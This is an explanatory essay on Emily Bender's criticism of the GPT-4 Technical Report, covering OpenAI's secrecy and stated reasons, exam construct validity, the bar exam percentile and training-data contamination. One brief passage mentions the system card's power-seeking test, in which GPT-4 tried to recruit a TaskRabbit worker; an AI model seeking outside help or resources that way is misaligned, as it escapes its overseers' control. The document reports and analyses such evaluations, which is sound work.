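# Emily Bender's objection to the GPT-4 Technical Report

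## What the GPT-4 report withheld, and OpenAI's reasons

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT's paying subscribers could use it, and businesses could pay to send it inputs and receive its outputs through an API. OpenAI also published a 98-page technical report, which is a developer's own account of a model and its test results, usually without peer review. The GPT-4 Technical Report contained many test scores but almost no information about how OpenAI had built the model. Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, was among the researchers who objected. She argued that such a report fails as science because outsiders cannot tell how the results came about or what the tests measure.

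A language model learns from training data, mostly text. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output for a given input. The architecture is the design of the network, including its size. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, while an API customer sees only the inputs and outputs.

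### What the report contains

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is mostly about results. OpenAI gave the model simulated versions of exams written for people and converted its scores into percentiles of human test takers. On the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. GPT-4 did worse on some other tests, scoring 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature and rating below the 5th percentile on the programming-contest site Codeforces. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it answered 86.4% correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

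OpenAI also checked for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It scored each exam with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower score. Readers cannot repeat this check without the training data, which OpenAI withheld.

Another part of the report is a forecast. A training run of this size is too large for much trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to learn from small models how the big one would turn out. It trained smaller models by the same method, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to them:

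L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computation spent on training, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text), and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's own C to predict its loss, and later judged the prediction very accurate. It made a similar forecast for part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Even here, OpenAI does not give the fitted values of a, b and c. It measured the loss on its own internal code, and it plots computation as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers cannot see how much computation GPT-4 used.

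A system card follows the appendices. In it, OpenAI describes the model's risks, safety tests and safeguards, covering topics including bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to test the model for dangerous behavior.

Section 2 of the GPT-4 Technical Report describes in a few lines how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard network design for language models. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using publicly available data and data licensed from other parties. It then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training. Citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of its design, the chips and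 amount of computation used in training, how it put the dataset together, and how it trained the model. It also withheld anything "similar", which could cover almost any other technical detail.

### Competition and safety

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist at the time, explained the decision in interviews that appeared the next day. Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for the technology site The Verge, that Sutskever called both reasons, competition and safety, "self evident". Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change once models made it easy to cause a great deal of harm.

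Sutskever ranked the reasons the same way for Fortune. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reports that the secrecy was mainly meant to keep rivals from quickly replicating the model, with safety a reason to limit information about more capable models in the future. Competition therefore seems to have been the main reason in GPT-4's case, and safety a reason OpenAI expected to need later. Sutskever's colleagues told Kahn slightly more than OpenAI had put in the report. Jakub Pachocki attributed the model's better accuracy partly to its larger size and larger training data, and Ryan Lowe said OpenAI had fine-tuned it for about six months, partly on conversations GPT-4 had generated. OpenAI still would not say how large the model or the data were.

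The Verge also asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had withheld details of its training data because it feared lawsuits. He answered that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when the reporter asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever said of the company's past approach, arguing that it makes no sense to open-source AI if it is going to become extremely potent. He saw some "merit" in the argument that outside study helps people develop safeguards, and Vincent notes that OpenAI had given certain academic and research institutions access to its systems for this reason.

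OpenAI said in the report that it planned to make more technical details available to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". It did not name the third parties or set a date, and it remains unclear whether anyone received the details. OpenAI gave testers and research institutions access to the model, but this does not show that they received the details, since someone can question a model without knowing its size or what data it was trained on.

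OpenAI had already given the safety reason in its 2018 Charter, where it wrote that it expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It did not cite commercial rivalry as a reason for secrecy. It worried about a race that would leave no time for precautions, and pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. (OpenAI defines this as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) Simon Willison, who compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement, found that the company removed a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" the same year.

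OpenAI put the idea into practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would release only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It then released larger versions in stages, which gave OpenAI and others time to study the effects of each, and shared the largest ones early with partners in AI and security. After six months it had released a version with 774 million parameters and planned to release the full model within a few more months. OpenAI called this approach an experiment. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

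The precedent gives little support to OpenAI's position in 2023. OpenAI cited safety as its reason for withholding GPT-2, but it still published the parameter count and described the source of the training text, which was 8 million web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. It disclosed neither for GPT-4. More capable models may call for stricter rules, but competition explains the missing parameter count better than safety does, because it is hard to name a misuse that depends on knowing how many parameters a model has.

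### How others replied

Some critics doubted that OpenAI had given its real reasons. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, tweeted that others with the resources could do what the company was doing. "They are just protecting their place in the market," he wrote, in a reply reproduced in Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*. If Riedl was right, secrecy could only delay a capable rival, much as OpenAI had conceded over GPT-2. A delay can be useful for safety, but any company with a lead would also want one, so we cannot tell from his observation whether OpenAI was motivated by safety or by competition.

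Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at the data company Nomic AI, suspected a third motive. In the Twitter thread *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) found it hard to believe that competition and safety were the only reasons, because hiding training data also makes it harder for people to sue over the use of their work. Artists were then suing Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on a public dataset that, as Vice points out, people could search for their own pictures. Schmidt inferred this motive from an incentive, which is weak evidence. But the incentive was real, and Sutskever's answers to The Verge did not rule out the motive.

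William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's business reasons for withholding details ("You have every right to do that as a company") but thought it was setting a "bad precedent". He argued that when the model went wrong, as he was sure it would, outside researchers would have no way to work out and propose a fix.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was the most sympathetic of the four. She told The Verge that OpenAI's reasons were good, but she worried about the concentration of power and about who decides, saying "It shouldn't be up to individual companies". She wanted agreed practices, with independent third parties examining a model's risks and whether to release it. OpenAI's promise about third parties met a small part of this, but they would only advise OpenAI, which would still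 make the decisions.

### Weights, recipe and data documentation

People on both sides of this argument were often talking about different kinds of disclosure. A developer can release a model's weights. It can publish the model's architecture, size, training method and the computation used, in enough detail for a competent team to build something similar. It can also describe which sources, languages and periods the training data covers and how the data was filtered, without releasing the data or the model.

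The safety reason is strongest for weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), written for two models whose weights it released, explains that determined attackers could retrain such a model to override its safety training, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access. A training recipe is less dangerous because few organizations can afford to follow it, so the concern would be rival laboratories and governments more than individual criminals. The safety reason seems very weak for data documentation. OpenAI disclosed that most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, and a similar statement about languages or types of source would hardly help anyone do harm. A detailed guide to the hazardous material in a dataset might help them, but a developer could leave it out.

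Competition is a reason to withhold the weights, the training recipe and the documentation, though not equally. A rival with the weights would have the product itself, and one with the recipe could skip many expensive experiments. Documentation would also help rivals if Sutskever is right that training data is technology, but a general description would reveal much less than a full list of sources. OpenAI did not cite copyright liability, which would mainly be a reason to withhold information about the data.

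Schmidt had asked what data GPT-4 was trained on so that people could judge where it would fail, and he compared it to a self-driving car with no experience of snow. Sutskever's argument against open-sourcing answers a request for the weights, or perhaps the training method, but not Schmidt's question about the data. Bender, who considers documentation a safety measure, accused OpenAI of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies".

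OpenAI's own releases show that a developer can grant one of the three without the others.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | gpt-oss (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Small version first, larger ones in stages | Withheld | Released |
| Recipe | Size and training objective published, training code withheld | General type of model and method only | Detailed architecture, size and computing time; training method in outline |
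| Data documentation | Number of pages and how OpenAI selected them | "Publicly available" and licensed data | Three sentences on the main training data |

OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers and took 2.1 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips to train. It says that the models first learned from trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, that it filtered out harmful content, and that the models' knowledge ends in June 2024. So OpenAI still withheld most of what Schmidt had asked for when it opened a model, and the safety reason can hardly account for that.

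### Sutskever's forecast

Sutskever also predicted in March 2023 that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". By 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying something close to the opposite. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) quotes remarks about openness that he made on Reddit, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with a cheap and capable open model. In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, and argued in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that open models enable "safer, more transparent AI development".

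This was only a partial reversal. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reports that OpenAI kept the training data and methods behind its most advanced models secret. Goldman also cites the analyst Dylan Patel, who observed that OpenAI had built gpt-oss from publicly known architectural components and so gave away no valuable designs. Before the release, OpenAI tested for misuse by retraining the larger model as an attacker might, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. All this is arguably consistent with Sutskever's argument, which was about models powerful enough to make great harm easy.

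By late 2026, examples of that kind of harm were easier to find. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop these resellers, because they sell access through an API. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses.

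Stronger evidence for Sutskever's position comes from a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). The report describes an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found it about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, so its finding warrants some caution, but the US standards institute NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open one to date at cyber tasks. The committees write that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

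The committees still do not conclude that open models are a mistake. American companies are adopting the Chinese ones because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen want an American open-weight initiative as well as limits on the Chinese models. Sutskever's prediction about opinion has so far failed, because OpenAI has released weights again and legislators who are alarmed by open models want their own country to make more of them. His worry about weights looks better founded than it did in 2023, but it has little bearing on data documentation, because an attacker who downloads a model does not need to know what it was trained on.

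## Bender's argument that the report fails as science

Bender began criticizing the GPT-4 report on Twitter as soon as OpenAI published it, in threads dated 14, 15, 27 and 29 March 2023. On 7 April, she and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, discussed the system card and a Microsoft paper on the same model in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (Bender and Hanna, 2023). Bender called OpenAI's use of human exams a "scientific failure" and the report "non-technical ad copy". Much of her criticism amounts to saying that the report is unverifiable.

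If OpenAI published everything about GPT-4, most of Bender's claims would no longer apply, but her objection to the exams still would.

### Documentation and the four omissions

Bender had worked on documentation for years. In 2018 she and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a structured description of a collection of text or speech. The compilers record why they chose the material, which language varieties it contains, who the speakers and annotators were, and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. The same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets of any kind. A dataset's makers answer questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and which uses suit it. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe the trained model. They cover its intended uses and its training and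 test data, and report its accuracy separately for different groups of people, so that a good average cannot hide a bad result for one group.

Like Schmidt, Bender holds that without such documentation nobody can judge a model's biases or its fitness for a particular use. For example, a company that wants to sort letters from Nigerian customers would want to know whether the model was trained on much Nigerian English. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 System Card* that model cards had inspired the format, but Bender pointed out on the podcast that the card lacks "any description of the data the thing is trained on". Hanna called it a "facade of documentation". Mitchell's team had foreseen that some developers could not describe their training data in full and asked them for at least minimal details, such as how the data was distributed across the relevant groups, but OpenAI did not provide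 these either.

One can reply that people find out what a model does by testing it. OpenAI had the MMLU questions machine-translated into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier model had in English. Someone who wants to use the model in Latvian learns more from a Latvian test than from the share of Latvian in the training data. This reply seems right but incomplete, because testers find only the failures they think to look for, and documentation helps them decide where to look. Bender's claim is too strong if it means that nobody can judge a model's biases without documentation, but reasonable if it means that people will judge them late and incompletely.

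In her March threads, Bender listed four things OpenAI had left out: the training data, the carbon footprint, the architecture and the training method. Unlike the other three, the carbon footprint is not needed to judge whether the test scores are sound, but it bears on whether the model was worth its environmental impact. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, separately criticized this omission, telling Vice that the environmental impact and the hours of human evaluators' work "just get swept under the rug". OpenAI's competitive reason for withholding details arguably applies to the carbon footprint too, since rivals could have used an energy figure to estimate how much computation went into training.

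The other three omissions support the further claim that outsiders cannot reason about how GPT-4 produces its results. If the model answers a legal question correctly, it may have applied a rule to new facts, or its training data may have contained the question or a very similar one. These possibilities lead to different expectations about how the model will answer the next question, but a reader of the report cannot tell which is true.

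Scientists can study a system without knowing its design by varying the inputs and watching the outputs, and this works on GPT-4 to some extent. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, describe how GPT-4 solved most Codeforces programming contest problems from before its training data ended and failed on later ones. This strongly suggests, even without access to the training data, that it had at least partly memorized the earlier solutions. But Kapoor and colleagues add that the inference works in only one direction, because a model that does equally well on old and new questions may have been trained on both. So outsiders can rarely show that a score was not inflated by memorization.

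### Human exams and construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure, in the kind of subject being tested. A driving test has it to the extent that people who pass can drive safely on other days and roads. Bender objects that OpenAI gave GPT-4 exams designed for people, and that no one had established what those exams measure in a language model.

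The people who license lawyers assume that a candidate who can recall and apply the law on the bar exam can also do much that the exam doesn't test, such as interviewing a client or noticing that a case has changed since last year. This assumption is shaky even for people. Kapoor and colleagues note that critics have long complained that the exam overemphasizes subject knowledge and underemphasizes practical skills, which are harder to test. The assumption is shakier for language models, because they are best at subject knowledge and their training data includes many textbook cases resembling the exam's. Bender granted on the podcast that the exam is meant to measure something in people, though one can argue about how well it does. For language models, she said, "nobody has shown that it maps to anything valuable or interesting".

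The theory behind this comes from a position paper Bender co-wrote two years earlier, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. The paper compares this museum with two influential benchmarks, ImageNet for recognizing objects in pictures and GLUE for understanding language. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress toward general vision or language ability. Raji and colleagues argued that a real measure of general ability would need tasks chosen systematically or based on a theory of that ability, and that the tasks in these benchmarks looked more like whatever their makers had available.

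They contrast this with how benchmarking began in the 1980s, in speech recognition and machine translation, where the test was a sample of the job itself. They object only to the claim to generality and do not deny that benchmarks are useful. The paper applies this principle to ImageNet but does not discuss human exams. Bender extended it to the bar exam in 2023.

OpenAI says it wants models that understand and generate text in "more complex and nuanced scenarios", and that it evaluated GPT-4 on exams to test its capabilities in such scenarios. It offers no evidence that the exams measure those capabilities. OpenAI might answer that it never said GPT-4 could practice law, and the report's abstract does describe the model as "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". But its stated reason for using the exams is still a claim about what they measure.

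This part of the argument does not depend on secrecy. If OpenAI had published every document GPT-4 learned from, readers could check whether the bar exam questions were among them, but they would still not know whether a high score means that the model can advise a client. Researchers could investigate that without any disclosure by comparing several closed models' exam scores with lawyers' judgments of the models' legal work.

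The "scientific failure" Bender describes is common across the field, and the GPT-4 report is a prominent example. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. They found that 38.2% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing sources. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes cases where the designers merely suggested that their test better captured what users want. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gives a lower estimate, that "few, if any" benchmarks have been validated in this way.

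A more serious reply is that a test can be useful without measuring any human trait. If models with higher exam scores also turn out to be more helpful at work, a buyer can use the scores without settling what they measure. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It analyzed 96 configurations of recent models that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or multi-step office tasks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the work-like tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. However, the study compares tests with other tests, not with helpfulness at work, and part of the pattern comes from newer models doing better at everything.

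Studies of real work have mixed results. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with one of 13 models, and found that each year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8%. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied developers' work around a US export control directive that cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of the model's users switched to one that scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had used the weaker model throughout. When the developers had Fable 5, the share of their code changes accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. This result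 is limited as evidence against benchmarks because over 90% of the changes were accepted in any case, nearly always by the developers who had written them, which left little room for a better model to show an improvement.

Together, these studies suggest that scores reflect large differences between generations of models fairly well, but small ones poorly. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the bar exam was large, so it probably did indicate that GPT-4 was more useful. But Bender's objection seems to hold for OpenAI's percentiles, which compare the model with people. That comparison means little unless the exam measures the same thing in both, and a correlation among models cannot establish that.

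### Forecasts, peer review and citations

OpenAI wrote in the report that "accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety", and hoped that registering predictions before training would become "a common goal in the field". Bender thought this conflicted with the rest of the document, because OpenAI presented itself as an advocate for the science of prediction while withholding the details other scientists would need to practice it.

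In OpenAI's defense, a forecast made before the result is known is good evidence even when the forecaster keeps some of the method private, and the kind of curve OpenAI used came from published research that others can apply to their own models. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI about what it predicted and when. OpenAI says it registered its predictions before training ended, but it doesn't say where. It could have removed this objection by publishing the forecast in advance, even without releasing the training data.

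Bender also objected that the work had bypassed peer review. In November 2023, in a thread about a Reuters story on OpenAI, she explained that she put the company's "research" in scare quotes because it "isn't bothering with peer review, just posting things on their website". She argued that whoever makes an extraordinary claim bears the burden of proof, and that reviewers should examine the evidence. In *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction*, published that following June, Bender and Hanna (2024) likewise accused Google DeepMind of using a preprint server to "dodge peer review".

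Much sound research appears before peer review, including some that Bender relies on. The proposal for datasheets circulated as a preprint for more than three years before a journal published it, but readers could judge it in the meantime because it included everything a reviewer would need. Reviewers could not have checked the GPT-4 report properly without details that OpenAI withheld. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, made the same distinction when he described OpenAI's and Microsoft's claims as "unreviewed and unreviewable" in late March 2023.

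The complaint about self-citation is the weakest part of the case. Hanna guessed on the podcast that about 70 of roughly 100 references in the system card, not the technical report, were to OpenAI's own unreviewed work. Several references the hosts opened during the episode came from elsewhere, including two published papers by Nicholas Carlini of Google, a paper they attributed to Stanford and Google researchers, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bender herself used the phrase "self-citation cycles" about the sources behind a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. A developer has to cite its earlier systems when it describes a new one. This is a problem only where no outsider has checked the earlier work, so the underlying complaint is about review and disclosure.

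### Others who objected

Other researchers reached similar conclusions in the same weeks. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the Allen Institute for AI tweeted, "It's a product. Not science." Luccioni told Vice that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on "results that I can't verify or replicate". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said that the name "technical report" was misleading for a document without technical details.

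Marcus made the most sustained case. In a post that Communications of the ACM republished, he called GPT-4 "a step backwards for science" and listed omissions similar to those Bender identified. He concluded that without knowing what explains the model's success, nobody can predict its failures. He later compared OpenAI to Coca-Cola, which may keep its formula secret but should not expect scientific credit for it. He also relayed the computer scientist Ernest Davis's worry that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a researcher who tries a new question on the model may make it useless for later tests.

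Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and reasoning in AI, was more cautious. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell (2023) described the experiments in Microsoft's paper on GPT-4 as "unreproducible and un-probe-able", because outsiders had neither the version tested nor its training data. She called for independent evaluation to replace the "just trust us" results in companies' technical reports. She added that even robust results of this kind would be hard to interpret, which is close to Bender's point about the exams. She also endorsed a statement by Bender and her co-authors from an earlier paper on the risks of language models. In it, they called for regulation under which developers would be "required to document and disclose the training data and model architectures".

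Marcus and Bender disagreed about the danger. Marcus thought OpenAI and Microsoft were releasing "extraordinarily powerful yet unreliable systems", and wanted society to consider shutting the projects down if the companies would not be more open. Bender thought describing the systems as extraordinarily powerful was part of the problem.

### A sales tactic or a sincere belief

Bender offered two explanations for OpenAI's secrecy in March 2023. One was that secrecy helps sell the product, because people are more likely to believe a model is intelligent when they cannot see how it produces its results. The other was that OpenAI's staff sincerely think the model could be dangerous and believe they are protecting the world by hiding how it works.

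Bender mostly infers that the warnings are a sales tactic from who benefits. In the November thread she argued that warnings of an AI takeover serve "to suggest that the software is powerful, even magically so". That describes an effect of the warnings but doesn't establish the motive for them. She had somewhat more evidence that the warnings are sincere. She pointed to the space that the system card gives to whether GPT-4 might seek power, including the test in which it tried to recruit a TaskRabbit worker, and to Sutskever's reported remark that ChatGPT might be conscious "if you squint". By November she was writing that OpenAI's employees "actually believe they're creating autonomous thinking machines". Both explanations could be true, since a company can profit from beliefs that its employees honestly hold.

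Neither motive is the one that Sutskever himself ranked first, which was to keep rivals from copying the model. A company could want that without wishing to mystify its customers or fearing its product. Bender's account of the motives is therefore incomplete, but her scientific objections do not depend on it, because readers lack the training data whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

She has since put more weight on marketing. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), she and Hanna treat forecasts of AI catastrophe and of AI utopia as two forms of the same hype. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes what she told the BBC about companies that advertise the dangers of their own products: "It's just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power." It was easier to call such claims unsubstantiated in 2023, when readers had little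 besides OpenAI's own tests to go on. By 2026 outsiders had measured some of what AI models could do. Merali measured their effect on professionals' working time, and NIST tested the hacking abilities of Zhipu's open model.

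## What outsiders found when they checked the report's claims

Researchers began checking the GPT-4 report within days of its publication. They could question the model, buy old exam questions and compare OpenAI's figures with public records, and they were able to check more than Bender's criticism would suggest. Sometimes they were stuck because OpenAI had kept the training data secret. For the bar exam and the TaskRabbit test, though, they lacked an account of how the test was scored or run, which OpenAI had no obvious reason to hide.

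### The bar exam percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays and practical writing tasks. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito ran the exam on GPT-4 with two colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext; OpenAI did not run it itself. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the writing half, for a total of 298. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) gives the total as about 297.

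Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, checked the score and the percentile separately. For the multiple-choice half, he bought official questions, followed the original team's published method and ran the test 50 times. GPT-4 answered 75.6% correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original, so this part of the score held up. But the result depended on the prompt. When the prompt only asked it to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right, or about 150 points. When the prompt included worked examples, it got 79.5%, or about 164. Among people who take the exam in July, those scores are at the 70th and 95th percentiles.

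The essay score is less certain. Official graders are trained, use a detailed rubric and first practice on a shared set of 30 essays so that their marks agree. The Katz team reported no rubric. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose scores are unpublished, and at first they knew which answers came from the model. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks were as high or higher, but those lawyers apparently had no rubric either. Martínez showed that the essay score of 140 is uncertain, but he did not regrade the essays and so could not show that it is too high. GPT-4 almost certainly passed anyway, since the usual pass mark is 270 and it would have failed only if the graders had been 28 points too generous.

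The percentile is the weakest of the three figures. OpenAI attributed its percentiles to official score distributions and listed its sources, but Martínez found that none of those sources covered the Uniform Bar Exam, whose makers publish no percentiles. The best clue to the source was a footnote in the Katz team's draft, which mentioned a chart "from a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the benchmark was the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Many people who take the exam in February do so because they failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking it. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and about 282 on a July one.

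Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against several groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figure for first-time takers takes only a little arithmetic. Their mean on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and the exam's makers scale the essays to match, so the mean for the whole exam is about 287.6. The makers do not publish the standard deviation (σ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean). Martínez inferred it from New York's pass mark and pass rate, assuming that scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. In his conversion table 31% of first-timers score below 270. On a normal curve the lowest 31% lie at least 0.496 standard deviations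 below the mean, so

σ ≈ (287.6 − 270) / 0.496 ≈ 35.5

GPT-4's 298 is therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35.5 ≈ 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, and about 62% of a normal curve lies below that point. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, we remove the 31% who scored under 270, which gives (62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%. Martínez reports the 45th percentile in his results but the 48th in his abstract. His table lists the 48th for a score of 300, so the 45th seems right for 298.

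Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have hurt later students' learning. Neither reason answers the objection about repeaters. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4 would have needed about 320 points to reach the 90th percentile, 22 more than OpenAI reported.

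Martínez's estimates rest on assumptions about the spread of scores, and I would not put much weight on the difference between the 62nd percentile and the 68th. But OpenAI had presented its percentiles as the low end of the plausible range, which was wrong for the bar exam. GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5, which Martínez puts at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers. None of this work required the training data. If OpenAI had named the chart in its appendix, any reader could have found the problem in March 2023.

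### Contamination

OpenAI found no overlap between the bar exam and GPT-4's training data. It checked by removing spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, then picking three random 50-character stretches from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training text, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated.

On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, the check flagged 39% of the questions, and GPT-4 did worse on these than on the others, with 64% correct against 84%. Leaving them out raised its score from 163 (the 88th percentile) to 169 (the 97th), and OpenAI reported the lower score. If GPT-4 had memorized the flagged questions, it should have done better on them. They may have been harder, or some matches may have come from reading passages that were online without the questions, since the check ignored the answers. Across all the exams,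 removing flagged questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect. But the same pattern could appear if the check was poor at finding memorized questions.

OpenAI acknowledged that its method could miss a match if the wording differed slightly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called the method "superficial and sloppy" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* in March 2023. They pointed out that it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed, and recommended measuring similarity of meaning instead. They also guessed that the bar exam was the one test with fresh questions, because outside collaborators had run it, but the Katz team used official questions that the exam's makers had already released.

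Outsiders could not search GPT-4's training data, so they compared how it did on programming problems published before and after the data's cutoff. The data mostly ended in September 2021, while Codeforces publishes new problems all year. If GPT-4 solved these problems by reasoning alone, its success rate should not drop suddenly at the cutoff. The engineer Horace He noticed that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested it on problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and solved none published after 12 September. Codeforces is unlikely to have become so much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

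Larger studies found the same drop. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft-led study, tested GPT-4 on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems. On problems published after the model's training cutoff, its success rate fell from 81% to 12% for easy problems, from 44% to zero for medium ones, and from 11% to zero for hard ones. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 94% of the older easy problems and 20% of the newer ones.

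Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, looked for a subtler sign of contamination. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a rough measure of how often the problem appeared in GPT-4's training data. They then used a regression to estimate how the share of test cases that GPT-4's program passed varied with this count, holding the problem's difficulty fixed. For the 6,738 problem records from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count multiplied the odds of passing by 1.045 (95% confidence interval 1.039 to 1.051). For the 1,378 from after the cutoff, the multiplier was 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014), which means no effect.

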